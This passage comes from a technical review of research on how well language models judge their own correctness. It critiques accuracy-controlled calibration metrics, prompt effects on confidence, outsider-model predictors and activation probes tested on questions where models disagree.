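To see whether these controls matter in practice, the researchers compared small and large versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS. They also compared the same model with more and less reasoning, using three sizes of Qwen3 and two of GPT-OSS. The questions came from two factual datasets (FreshQA and TriviaQA) and three that need more reasoning (GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro). They measured confidence using stated percentages, P(True), and self-consistency, which is the share of ten sampled answers that match the first one.

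Here, a ranking reversal means that the model with the better raw score has the worse score after a control. Among the small and large pairs, between 0% and 53% of comparisons reversed, depending on the control, the score and the source of confidence. The highest rate, 8 of 15 comparisons across three pairs and five datasets, was for the ECE of stated percentages after reweighting. Among the reasoning comparisons, the highest rate was 65%, for self-consistency with the shared pool.

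In 71.7% of the 120 combinations of model pair, dataset and source of confidence, at least one of the three controls changed which model had the lower ECE. This is a generous way to count reversals, because each combination has three chances to reverse and a tiny gap that changes sign counts as much as a large one.

In the appendix, Yang and colleagues give a stricter count that includes only reversals sampling noise can't easily explain. They resampled the questions 2,000 times and counted a reversal only if the raw gap and the controlled gap were both clearly different from zero, in opposite directions. For at least one control, 31 of the 120 combinations met this test for ECE and 45 met it for the Brier score. Reversals were generally rarer when the accuracy gap was below 10 points, as the argument predicts, but above 10 points they didn't keep getting more common as the gap grew.

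Some entries in the results look like copying errors. For Llama-3.1-70B on LiveBench, the stated percentages and P(True) have the same raw score and the same shared-pool score to three digits. The same thing happens for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on GPQA Diamond. Two different measures of confidence would hardly ever agree this exactly.

The TriviaQA results for Qwen2.5 don't have this problem, and they show how much the controls can disagree. The small model (7 billion parameters) was right on 41.4% of the questions and the large one (72 billion) on 71.7%. Lower ECE is better:

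| ECE on TriviaQA | Stated percentage, 7B | Stated percentage, 72B | P(True), 7B | P(True), 72B | Self-consistency, 7B | Self-consistency, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers, unweighted | 0.328 | 0.206 | 0.259 | 0.174 | 0.089 | 0.117 |
| Same result on both models | 0.270 | 0.276 | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.122 | 0.142 |
| Reweighted to 41.4% accuracy | 0.328 | 0.400 | 0.259 | 0.325 | 0.089 | 0.227 |
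| Shared pool of answers | 0.284 | 0.186 | 0.257 | 0.147 | 0.078 | 0.224 |

When the models state their confidence as percentages, the large model leads by 0.12 before reweighting. Reweighting makes each of its errors count 3.6 times as much as each right answer and puts it 0.07 behind. The models are practically tied on questions where both had the same result, and the large model leads by 0.10 on the shared pool.

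Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the reweighted score by default, because it uses every answer, and checking it against the score on the questions with matching results. In 79.2% of the combinations, these two controls agreed on whether the raw ranking reversed. The researchers treat such agreement as a sign that the conclusion is stable. If only the shared pool gives a different ranking, they attribute the difference to the choice of answers in the pool.

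### Reweighting a calibrated model

The recommended control can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated, which is a serious problem. The following example is not from the paper. Suppose A is again right 80% of the time but now always states 80%, so its ECE is zero. B is right 60% of the time and always states 70%, so its ECE is 0.1. The results on the 100 questions are the same as before.

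| Comparison | Accuracy being compared | ECE of A | ECE of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers, unweighted | 80% and 60% | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| A reweighted to B's accuracy | 60% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B reweighted to A's accuracy | 80% | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Same result on both models | 79% | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Reweighting A to 60% accuracy reverses the ranking, even though A's stated confidence exactly matched its original accuracy. The reweighting counts A's errors double but leaves its confidence unchanged, so A is scored as overconfident. If A had really been right only 60% of the time and was still calibrated, its stated confidence would have been 60%.

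The result also depends on which model we reweight, and that choice is arbitrary. ACE reweights the more accurate model to match the less accurate one. If we instead reweight B, the less accurate model, to match A, then A wins. Both versions equalise accuracy perfectly, so equal accuracy can't be enough to make the comparison fair.

Weather and economic forecasters have studied the same problem under the name "forecaster's dilemma". After a financial crisis, for example, people praise whoever predicted it, which favours forecasters who always predict disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated this in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) with one forecaster who made the best possible predictions and another who added a large constant to each of them. Over all 10,000 observations, the good forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the exaggerator 6.96. On only the highest 5% of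 outcomes, the exaggerator had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

They also explain a more general result, which applies directly to ACE. The Brier score is "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true probability. Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the confidence that gets the best reweighted Brier score is

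$$c=\frac{w_{\text{right}}\,p}{w_{\text{right}}\,p+w_{\text{wrong}}(1-p)}$$

With the weights 0.75 and 2, a model gets its best expected score by stating 60% confidence when its answer has an 80% chance of being right, and 27% when the chance is 50%. The reweighted score therefore rewards understating confidence.

Keeping only questions with matching results has the same flaw, because it also selects answers by whether they were right. If B had stated 60% every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated on the full set. But on the 70 questions where A and B had the same result, B was right 79% of the time, so its ECE would have been 0.19. The two controls can therefore share a bias, which makes their agreement less reassuring than Yang and colleagues suggest. The usual advice in forecasting is to group by the forecast instead. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), for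 example, recommends grouping predictions by their value and averaging the outcomes in each group. The ordinary ECE does roughly this.

The paper comes closest to answering this in an appendix that justifies the weights by analogy with causal inference. Researchers comparing treated and untreated patients may reweight the groups to have the same mix of ages, because age can affect both who gets the treatment and who recovers. In the analogy, the choice of model corresponds to the treatment and correctness corresponds to age. But correctness is a result of which model gave the answer, not a cause of it, so adjusting for correctness removes part of what we are trying to compare.

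The appendix also states the assumption behind the weights, which it calls conditional exchangeability. Among right answers, and among wrong answers, the distribution of confidence should be comparable as accuracy changes. A model that always states 90% confidence satisfies this assumption, but a model that lowers its confidence when it is right less often, as a calibrated model should, violates it. The paper doesn't discuss what happens when the weights are applied to a calibrated model.

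### What a reversal means

Yang and colleagues show when the Brier score ranking of two models will reverse. They split the raw gap between the models into the gap they would have at a common accuracy and the part due to their difference in accuracy. In the example, A's raw Brier score is 0.16 and B's is 0.25, so A leads by 0.09. At a common accuracy of 60%, B leads by 0.03. The difference in accuracy shifts the gap by 0.12 in A's favor, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

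A reversal therefore shows that the raw lead depended on this difference in shares, which matters especially if someone wants to treat the lead as evidence of better self-assessment. But it doesn't show that the raw winner is worse calibrated. For someone choosing between A and B as they are, the unweighted ECE correctly shows that A's stated confidence matches its accuracy and B's doesn't.

The same distinction applies to Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA. The large model's Brier scores before and after reweighting (0.205 and 0.387) imply that its wrong answers have an average squared error of about 0.64, as if it had been 80% confident in each of them. Reweighting is useful here for describing the model's errors. The model is also overconfident, with an unweighted ECE of 0.206, but the reweighted ECE of 0.400 is not a better estimate of how overconfident it is.

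A fairer way to lower a strong model's accuracy would be to give it harder questions, chosen without looking at its answers. If A still stated 80% confidence on questions it got right only 60% of the time, its ECE would again be 0.2. This penalty would be fair because A could have lowered its confidence in response to the harder questions, whereas reweighting penalises A for errors it may have had no way to predict.

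Even a perfect control for accuracy would leave other ways for capability to raise the score. Reweighting doesn't change AUROC, so it can't remove the link between AUROC and answering skill that Servajean and Servajean found.

A model can also still score well by recognising which questions are hard, without judging its own answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. An estimator that used only a question's difficulty got an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83.

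### The effect of the prompt

Which model is better calibrated also depends on how researchers obtain the confidence scores. In the unweighted row of the Qwen2.5 results, which does not control for accuracy, the large model is better calibrated when confidence comes from stated percentages or P(True), but the small one is better calibrated with self-consistency.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, isolated one part of this problem by keeping each answer and its grade fixed while changing the prompt. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for 20 settings in total. In the original prompt, they asked each model for its best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then calculated a second confidence score, the average probability the model assigned to the words of that answer. They calculated this score for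 the same answer twice, once after the original prompt and once after a plain question.

The average of this word-probability score rose from 0.149 after the plain question to 0.732 after the original prompt. Its AUROC also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757, so the prompt changed how the score ranked the answers as well as its general level. In 8 of the 20 settings for ECE, and in 8 for AUROC, the choice of prompt changed whether stated or word-based confidence looked better, counting only changes that exceeded sampling noise.

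The prompt's effect on ECE depended on accuracy, much as the formula $|a-q|$ predicts. A constant confidence of 0.149 and one of 0.732 would have the same ECE at an accuracy of 44%, and above that the higher confidence would have the lower ECE. In the experiment, the original prompt gave the word-based score better calibration in 8 of the 10 settings where accuracy was above 50%, and in none where it was below. Accuracy and the prompt therefore can't be controlled separately, because reweighting the answers to a different accuracy may also change which prompt gives the better calibration.

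Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt rather than from where the answer began. Even switching between two prompts that didn't ask for confidence changed which of the two signals had the lower ECE in 4 settings. Changing the method of estimating ECE moved the gap between the signals by at most 0.027, compared with 0.287 for changing the prompt.

Yang and colleagues sensibly used the same confidence prompts for every model, but this may not be enough, because a prompt could raise one model's confidence more than another's. Kim and Kang compared two confidence signals within each model rather than comparing models with each other, so their results don't show how often such differences would change an ACE ranking. But they suggest it's worth repeating a comparison with another prompt before deciding one model is better calibrated.

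The wording of the answers could matter too, particularly for ACE's shared pool. On TriviaQA, models gave the dataset's standard form of a correct answer 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative. Two models that phrase the same answer differently might therefore get different ratings for it.

There is also some evidence that confidence is fairly robust. Xia and colleagues tested ten methods of estimating confidence on 11 models and found that most gave consistent scores when the prompt changed in ways that shouldn't matter and the answer kept its meaning. This may be compatible with Kim and Kang's result, because Xia and colleagues used prompts that were meant to be equivalent, whereas Kim and Kang compared a bare question with a prompt that gave the model different instructions. Minor rewording may therefore have little effect, while changing what the prompt asks for can alter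 the result.

Kim and Kang recommend that researchers publish the full prompt and report AUROC alongside ECE. They also advise against calling one signal better than another unless the 95% interval for the gap between them excludes zero.

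## Using a second model to predict the first model's correctness

Anyone who can read a question can guess how difficult it is. A test for privileged self-knowledge can therefore give a second model the same question and the same information about the answering model, then compare how well the two models predict whether the answer will be right. *Looking Inward* (2024) uses this approach for predictions about behaviour in general, and explains the reasoning with the example of a model that is bad at some task. If the model knows it is bad at the task only because it saw many examples of negative feedback, its knowledge probably isn't introspective, since another model could conclude the same thing from those examples.

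*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao et al., 2026) concludes that a model generally predicts whether its own answers are right no better than an unrelated model does. Its main experiment uses the same crossed training that Kadavath and colleagues tried on two 12-billion-parameter models, in which the answering model and a second model both learn from the answering model's graded answers. If the two models are equally capable and predict equally well, the answering model has no privileged self-knowledge that helps with this task. But it is difficult to find a second model that matches the first in every skill that helps with the prediction.

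### Showing and hiding the answer

Xiao and colleagues use the term "correctness model" for a model that predicts whether an answer is right. To build one, they collect a model's graded answers and ask the predictor a yes-or-no version of the P(True) question about each answer. Training adjusts a small set of added weights to move the predictor's probability of "yes" towards the grade.

The main comparison used Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, two models of similar size from different developers. Each learned to predict its own correctness and the other's on the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

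When the answer was shown, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. This is unsurprising because Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%, so Qwen can more often check an answer by solving the question. Llama also has to spot errors that it found plausible when answering. So Qwen could judge Llama's answers better than Llama does even if Llama had some self-knowledge.

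Hiding the answer is meant to remove this advantage by leaving the predictor nothing to check. The predictor receives only the question and the name of the answering model, and estimates whether that model will answer correctly, much as with P(IK). In this condition, the two models were almost tied, with accuracies of 77.6% and 78.2%.

### A tie at the level of "always yes"

Llama's accuracy on MMLU is 78.3%, so a predictor that always said "yes" would be right about Llama 78.3% of the time. That's slightly better than either trained model, but with 3,511 test questions, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, which is too large to rank the three. Two predictors that had learned only to say "yes" would also tie, whether or not Llama had any self-knowledge.

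Accuracy is a poor measure here because it ignores the predictor's confidence. Suppose a predictor gives hard questions 60% confidence and easy ones 95%. It predicts "correct" for all of them, so its accuracy equals the base rate even if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well. A predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained on Qwen2.5-72B's record, with the answers shown, came close to this. Its accuracy was 83.9%, only 0.4 points above always predicting "correct", but its AUROC was 0.776.

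AUROC is therefore the better measure of whether hidden-answer predictors learn anything. An appendix to the paper reports AUROC for two pairs of smaller models. In the table below, the "always yes" column shows each model's overall accuracy on MMLU, which might differ by about a point from its accuracy on the test questions.

| Model being predicted | Outsider | "Always yes" | Accuracy, itself | Accuracy, outsider | AUROC, itself | AUROC, outsider |
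|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | 71.5% | 72.8% | 73.7% | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6% | 76.5% | 74.9% | 0.756 | 0.714 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% | 73.7% | 73.1% | 0.720 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 69.4% | 69.0% | 0.728 | 0.703 |

The predictors were less than 4 points more accurate than "always yes", except for one that was slightly less accurate. Qwen2.5-7B's predictions of its own correctness appear in two versions of the same comparison, with accuracies of 72.8% and 73.7%. This 0.9-point difference is larger than the 0.6-point difference between the two large models.

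The AUROCs are more informative. They are all between 0.70 and 0.76, well above chance, and the repeated comparison gives almost the same value both times. So these predictors learned something from the record that always answering "yes" doesn't capture. The larger models probably did too, but their accuracies alone aren't enough to show it.

### Similar size, different judging skill

By AUROC, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each predict correctness better than Qwen2.5-7B does, both on their own answers and on Qwen2.5-7B's. Llama's advantage is 0.025 on its own answers and 0.017 on Qwen2.5-7B's, so the first result alone doesn't establish that Llama has self-knowledge.

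The average home advantage $h$ cancels out a fixed difference in skill between two judges. For Llama and Qwen2.5-7B it is

$$h=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.728-0.703)+(0.720-0.737)\bigr]=0.004$$

For the two Qwen models, the home advantage is 0.005. The sampling error on each AUROC is roughly 0.01, so neither value is distinguishable from zero, or from the 0.013 in the similar experiment by Kadavath and colleagues. This result supports Xiao and colleagues' conclusion better than the tie between the large models does, because the predictors clearly have some information and the comparison runs in both directions. It makes a large home advantage unlikely for these models, but a small one could easily go unnoticed.

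The same results show that hiding the answer doesn't make two judges equal. Llama-3.1-8B knows fewer of the answers than Qwen2.5-7B, yet it is better at predicting correctness from the question alone. When the answer is shown, Qwen2.5-7B is level with Llama on Qwen's answers (0.791 against 0.790) and ahead on Llama's (0.804 against 0.775). A natural explanation is that knowing the answer and recognising a hard question are separate skills, and that hiding the answer removes only the benefit of the first.

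Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B are matched only on size. If Qwen is better at recognising questions that models tend to get wrong, Llama could have some self-knowledge and still predict its own correctness no better than Qwen does. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models with more knowledge can be better predictors, which is why they hid the answer.

The same problem affects an earlier result from *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024). After training, Mistral models were often better than LLaMA models at estimating whether the LLaMA models' answers were right. That's useful for checking LLaMA's answers, but it could just mean that Mistral is the better judge.

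### What training on past grades can hide

Training could also erase a difference that existed beforehand. Suppose Llama can already predict that it will often get law questions wrong, and Qwen can't predict this about Llama. After training on thousands of graded examples, both can, so a tie at that point doesn't show that Llama had no advantage before training.

If the claim is that a model has privileged knowledge of its own correctness, the design is right to exclude knowledge that a second model can also learn. But that knowledge may still be real self-knowledge, and an untrained model could use it to warn a user who has no record of the model's past correctness.

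Graded examples probably teach a predictor a lot about questions. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) separates "question-side" information, which any model could use, from "model-side" information, such as whether a particular model has the fact it needs. On the factual dataset ParaRel, Llama-3-8B got nearly everything right in some domains and nearly everything wrong in others, so a predictor could take a question-side shortcut and do well just by recognising the domain. The question's format is another shortcut, because a guess at a two-way choice is right half the time and a guess at an open question almost never is.

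To estimate what the model-side information adds, Seo and colleagues use a subtraction:

$$\text{score}(\text{model-side})\approx\text{score}(\text{both})-\text{score}(\text{question-side})$$

One study found that existing methods of predicting errors rely heavily on shortcuts based on the question. Subtracting the question's contribution to isolate the model's self-knowledge assumes that the two add up, which is doubtful when they overlap. A model is often unsure about the same questions that look hard, and the subtraction attributes this overlap to the question. Using a second model as the predictor has the same effect, since anything both models can predict counts as the second model's contribution.

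*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* checks this more directly by training a model on incorrect answers, so it could learn only from the relationship between the questions and the grades. The model did surprisingly well, but much worse than one trained on the original answers.

Xiao and colleagues took a similar approach by removing information from the predictor's prompt one piece at a time. For a predictor trained on Llama-3.1-8B's record, the results were:

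| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None ("always yes") | 65.6% | 0.500 |
| Question | 70.4% | 0.735 |
| Question and chosen option | 74.5% | 0.810 |
| Question and full response | 79.2% | 0.857 |

The question alone accounts for about two thirds of the total improvement in AUROC over chance. This is consistent with the worry that training mainly teaches which questions are hard.

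The last row suggests another way the comparison could miss self-knowledge. Seeing the full response instead of just the chosen option raised accuracy by nearly 5 points, which the researchers attribute to phrasing. "I believe the answer is 4" and "4" give the same answer but may not be equally likely to be right. If Llama hedges when it is unsure, another model can use its wording to predict whether it is correct. A tie between judges who both see the full response therefore doesn't rule out self-knowledge, because Llama may have already expressed it in its answer.

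### The untrained comparison

The best available reply to the worry about training is to skip it. In the ICML version of the paper, Xiao and colleagues say their finding holds "whether trained or training-free". In the appendix, the untrained versions of two small models had these AUROCs:

| Judge | Predicting Qwen2.5-7B | Predicting Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.565 | 0.520 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.656 | 0.668 |

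Llama predicts both models' correctness better than Qwen does, so Qwen doesn't beat Llama at predicting Qwen's own correctness, which agrees with the paper's conclusion. But each model predicts its own correctness better than it predicts the other's. This home advantage is 0.03, about three times its approximate sampling error. After training, the same two models had a home advantage of 0.004 with the answer hidden and −0.014 with the answer shown.

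We'd expect this pattern if training let the outsider catch up, but the evidence is weak. The formula for $h$ assumes that the better judge leads by the same margin on both models' answers, which is hard to defend when one judge is close to guessing. Qwen might have scored 0.520 because it handled the prompt badly, not because it lacked some knowledge that Llama had. With one pair of models, we can't separate these explanations.

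Xiao and colleagues also give a reason to expect little self-knowledge. A model's performance depends on settings that it plausibly has no information about, such as its temperature or whether its weights have been compressed. Compressing Llama-3.1-8B to 4-bit precision changed its overall accuracy by less than a percentage point but changed whether it was right on 20% of the questions. Letting Qwen3-8B reason before answering changed whether it was right on 15%.

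This is a good argument against the idea that a model stores a fixed memory of its abilities, but it is less convincing against the idea that the model assesses itself when it gets a question. A compressed model also uses its compressed weights to judge the question, so its confidence could change along with its answers even if it has no information about the compression.

### A small predictor trained on eight models

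If an outsider can do as well as the model itself, one predictor might serve for many models. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the MMLU records of eight models, including Llama3-70B and Qwen3-8B itself. They then compared its predictions with the confidence that larger models gave their own answers, using P(True):

| Model being predicted | Judge | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
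| Llama3-70B | Itself, untrained | 79.8% | 0.200 | 0.584 |
| Llama3-70B | Eight-model predictor | 82.2% | 0.025 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, untrained | 87.0% | 0.074 | 0.861 |
| Qwen3-32B | Eight-model predictor | 87.1% | 0.029 | 0.877 |

The small predictor easily beats Llama3-70B's own confidence, despite having about a ninth as many parameters. But it had thousands of graded examples and Llama had none, so the comparison doesn't show whether Llama lacks self-knowledge. Llama's confidence was also close to that of a judge that called every answer right with near certainty, which would have scored an accuracy of about 78% and an ECE of about 0.22.

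The eight-model predictor has a much smaller advantage over Qwen3-32B, whose record it was not trained on. Qwen3-32B's untrained confidence separates right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the predictor does, although its calibration is worse. Much of the large gap for Llama3-70B may therefore be specific to that model or to how it responds to the P(True) prompt.

The eight-model predictor also had a higher AUROC than predictors trained on a single model's record for all eight models, by an average of 0.041 on MMLU and 0.031 in a separate run on TriviaQA. In one comparison, Qwen3-8B scored 0.835 when trained only on its own record and 0.867 when trained on all eight records. Both predictors start from Qwen3-8B, so both have access to any self-knowledge that model has. The gain therefore shows that more varied training examples help, but it doesn't test whether self-knowledge exists.

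Much of what the predictor learned seems to apply across models. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, removing the answering model's name from the prompt lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. On Phi-3-mini, a model whose record was not in its training data, the full predictor reached 0.876, compared with 0.853 for one trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. These results suggest that the predictor mostly uses models' histories to learn how to judge answers, although Xiao and colleagues emphasise the value of a model's history.

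Calibration transferred less well than discrimination. A predictor trained on MMLU had almost the same AUROC on TriviaQA as one trained on TriviaQA (0.896 and 0.895), but its ECE was 0.105 instead of 0.023. Adjusting its confidence with 5% of the TriviaQA data lowered the ECE to 0.031. Even on a single dataset, a trained predictor's ECE depends heavily on training details. Changing only the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update, from 16 to 1 raised ECE from 0.025 to 0.146, while accuracy improved slightly. A low ECE after this kind of training is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge.

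### Other comparisons with an outsider

The paper's plain-language summary limits the result to "several settings we test", which is about as much as the evidence supports. Related studies of behaviour other than correctness have found conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage for self-trained predictors, and *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that an outside model made better use of a model's history than the model itself did. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped predict it more than explanations from other models.

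*Masked by Consensus* (2026) reports a result similar to that of Xiao and colleagues, using small classifiers that predict correctness from a model's internal activations. On full test sets of maths problems, classifiers using another model's activations did as well as those using the answering model's own. On factual questions, the two kinds of classifier were comparable for two of the three models. The paper then examines whether such ties arise because models mostly get the same questions right and wrong, which would leave privileged information little chance to affect the score.

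## Testing only the cases where two signals disagree

To find out whether shared errors are hiding self-knowledge, *Masked by Consensus* compares predictions only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

### Self-probes and external probes

The experiment doesn't ask models how confident they are. It uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model calculates internally while processing text. A linear probe gives each activation a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

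$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at the end of the question, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer will be right. These activations come from before the model writes anything, so the probe has no answer to check. Training on graded answers sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$.

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found that such probes work on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on general trivia also predicted success on other factual datasets, and they did better than the models' stated confidence. So a good probe score shows that a model contains information about correctness, but the model might not use it when it assesses itself.

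In *Masked by Consensus*, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B answered factual questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka, and maths problems from MATH and GSM1K. HotpotQA normally comes with documents that contain the answer, but the researchers left these out, so the models had to rely on memory.

For each answering model, the researchers trained a self-probe on its own activations and external probes on the activations of the other two models and of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search and doesn't answer questions. All the probes for one answering model learned to predict the same grades, so only the activations differed. They trained separate probes at every fifth layer (a layer is one stage of the model's calculation) and averaged their AUROCs across layers. They then subtracted the best external probe's score from the self-probe's.

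Of the three models, only Gemma had an advantage on the full test sets. Its self-probe led by about 0.02 on each factual dataset, even with a much larger external model, Qwen3-32B, in the comparison. But Gemma's activations were usually also the best external predictor of the other models' correctness, so its lead could come from representing question difficulty better.

### How agreement between models can hide self-knowledge

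The two models in a pair were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. To see why this matters, suppose the answering model and an outsider are both right on 40 of 100 questions, both wrong on 40, and each the only one right on another 10. Suppose also that the outsider's activations perfectly predict whether the outsider will be right, and contain no other useful information.

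A probe on the outsider would give high confidence to the 50 questions the outsider gets right. It would predict whether the answering model is correct with an AUROC of 0.80, without any information specific to that model. If the self-probe also scored 0.80, the tie would be weak evidence about whether the answering model has privileged self-knowledge.

The 80% figure is less striking than it looks, because accurate models often agree by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions even if their errors were unrelated. At 60% accuracy, they would agree on 52%.

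Multiple-choice tests give better evidence of shared errors because researchers can check whether two models chose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often did, and that more accurate models had more correlated errors. If that trend continues, agreement will hide more self-knowledge as models improve.

Choosing an outsider from another company may not help much. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found six that all four got wrong. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models also gave some of the same wrong answers, each with high confidence. The sample is small, and the paper calls the comparison exploratory.

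Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a plausible wrong option can mislead almost every model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares how often two models share a wrong answer with how often the remaining models do so on the same question.

*Masked by Consensus* deals with agreement by testing the probes only on disagreements, which leaves 20 questions in the example. The answering model is wrong on these whenever the outsider is right, so the outsider's success can't serve as a proxy for the answering model's.

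The researchers still trained the probes on all the questions. If they had trained only on disagreements, an external probe could have used a perfect shortcut by learning to predict its own model's correctness and reversing the prediction.

### A small gap on factual questions

On the disagreements, the self-probe beat the best external probe in all nine combinations of answering model and factual dataset, by "~5%". That figure is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the self-probe closed:

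$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{self}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{external}}}{1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{external}}}$$

The differences in AUROC itself are smaller. These are the results on disagreements after the researchers added Qwen3-32B, both as an outsider and as an answering model:

| Self-probe's lead in AUROC | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | −0.010 |
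| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.015 | −0.009 |

All nine factual gaps were significant in the original comparison. With the larger model included, all nine stayed positive, but those for Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B on Mintaka were no longer significant. Qwen3-32B had significant gaps on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but not on Mintaka. The significance tests compare the probes across ten data splits with heavily overlapping training sets, which tends to make results look more certain than they are.

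Combining these gaps with the published percentages gives approximate AUROCs for the probes. For the three smaller models on factual questions, the best external probes scored between 0.48 and 0.56 and the self-probes between 0.50 and 0.57. The self-probe for Gemma on TriviaQA, which had the largest lead, scored only about 0.53. Even if the whole gap reflects privileged self-knowledge, the models have little of it on these questions.

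Averaging over layers understates what the best layers contain. When the researchers used each probe's best layer instead, the factual gaps for the three smaller models ranged from 0.030 to 0.081. The gap was around zero or slightly negative in the early layers, became reliably positive about 25% to 40% of the way through the network, and grew from there. The researchers think this fits a signal that builds up as the model retrieves a fact from memory.

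The signal could be as simple as recognising a name. In a separate test on the full datasets, the researchers replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns and trained new self-probes. On the factual datasets, these probes kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance. Models trained on different text will recognise different names, so familiarity could help predict whether a particular model is correct without any deeper self-assessment.

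### The penalty on external probes

Testing only on disagreements can turn the outsider's advantage into a disadvantage. In the example with 100 questions, the external probe has learned that the two models tend to succeed on the same questions. Their results match on 80 questions, but the test includes only the other 20. The probe gives high confidence to the ten that the answering model gets wrong and low confidence to the ten it gets right, so its AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0, below the 0.5 that a probe with no information would score.

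The real external probes did much better than this. But a score near 0.5 doesn't rule out a penalty. These probes were trained on the answering model's grades, so they could also learn about its particular strengths, which would raise their scores and could hide the penalty.

However, the penalty can't easily explain away the whole gap. It arises only if the outsider's activations contain information about the outsider's own correctness that the answering model's activations lack. If both sets of activations contained the same information about difficulty, the probes should rank the disagreements the same way and tie. A gap therefore suggests that at least one of the two models has some information specific to itself. But we can't tell from the gap which model has it, or how much of a 0.02 lead comes from the self-probe doing well rather than the external probe being misled.

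A fairer test could split the questions into two groups by whether the outsider answered correctly. In the example, the outsider got 50 questions right, of which the answering model got 40 right and 10 wrong. Researchers could measure how well each probe separates those 40 from those 10, then do the same for the 50 questions the outsider got wrong. The outsider's correctness is constant within each group, so it could not raise or lower a probe's score. The external probe from the example would score 0.5 in both groups, which is fair for a probe with no information specific to the answering model. This test would also use every question instead of about a fifth of them.

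The researchers discuss a different objection, that disagreements are harder questions and might change the activations in a way that favours self-probes. They reply that greater difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, but the external probes got worse by more. This is a reasonable answer to that objection, but it doesn't address the penalty, which would also make the external probes get worse by more.

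### Why there was no gap in mathematics

The maths results, which show no gap, are the best evidence that the gap on factual questions isn't purely an artefact. The researchers selected disagreements in the same way for both, and the models agreed about as often, so a method that always produced a gap should have produced one in maths too.

But the penalty depends on the outsider having information specific to itself. If success in maths depends mostly on the problem, there may be nothing to penalise. So we can't infer from the maths result how much the penalty contributes on factual questions.

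Of the two maths datasets, MATH provides stronger evidence than GSM1K. GSM1K has only 142 to 216 disagreements per pair of models, so each AUROC has a sampling error of roughly 0.04 to 0.05, which is too large to detect a gap of 0.02. MATH has 2,519 to 2,967 disagreements per pair and a sampling error of about 0.01, so an advantage as large as Gemma's on TriviaQA would probably have shown up on MATH.

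According to *Masked by Consensus*, maths shows no gap because a problem's difficulty depends on its structure, which any model can represent. Another possible reason is that the probes used activations from before the models began to answer, and whether a maths solution succeeds may depend on steps the model hasn't taken yet. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) for a maths solution, but at most 32 for a factual answer.

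*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that probes on GPT-OSS became worse at predicting the model's success rate as the model's reasoning level increased, while human-rated difficulty remained easier to predict from the activations. A model could therefore have privileged information about its maths solutions that appears only while it is working on them. Probes that use only the question would miss this information.

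### Separating correctness from self-judgment

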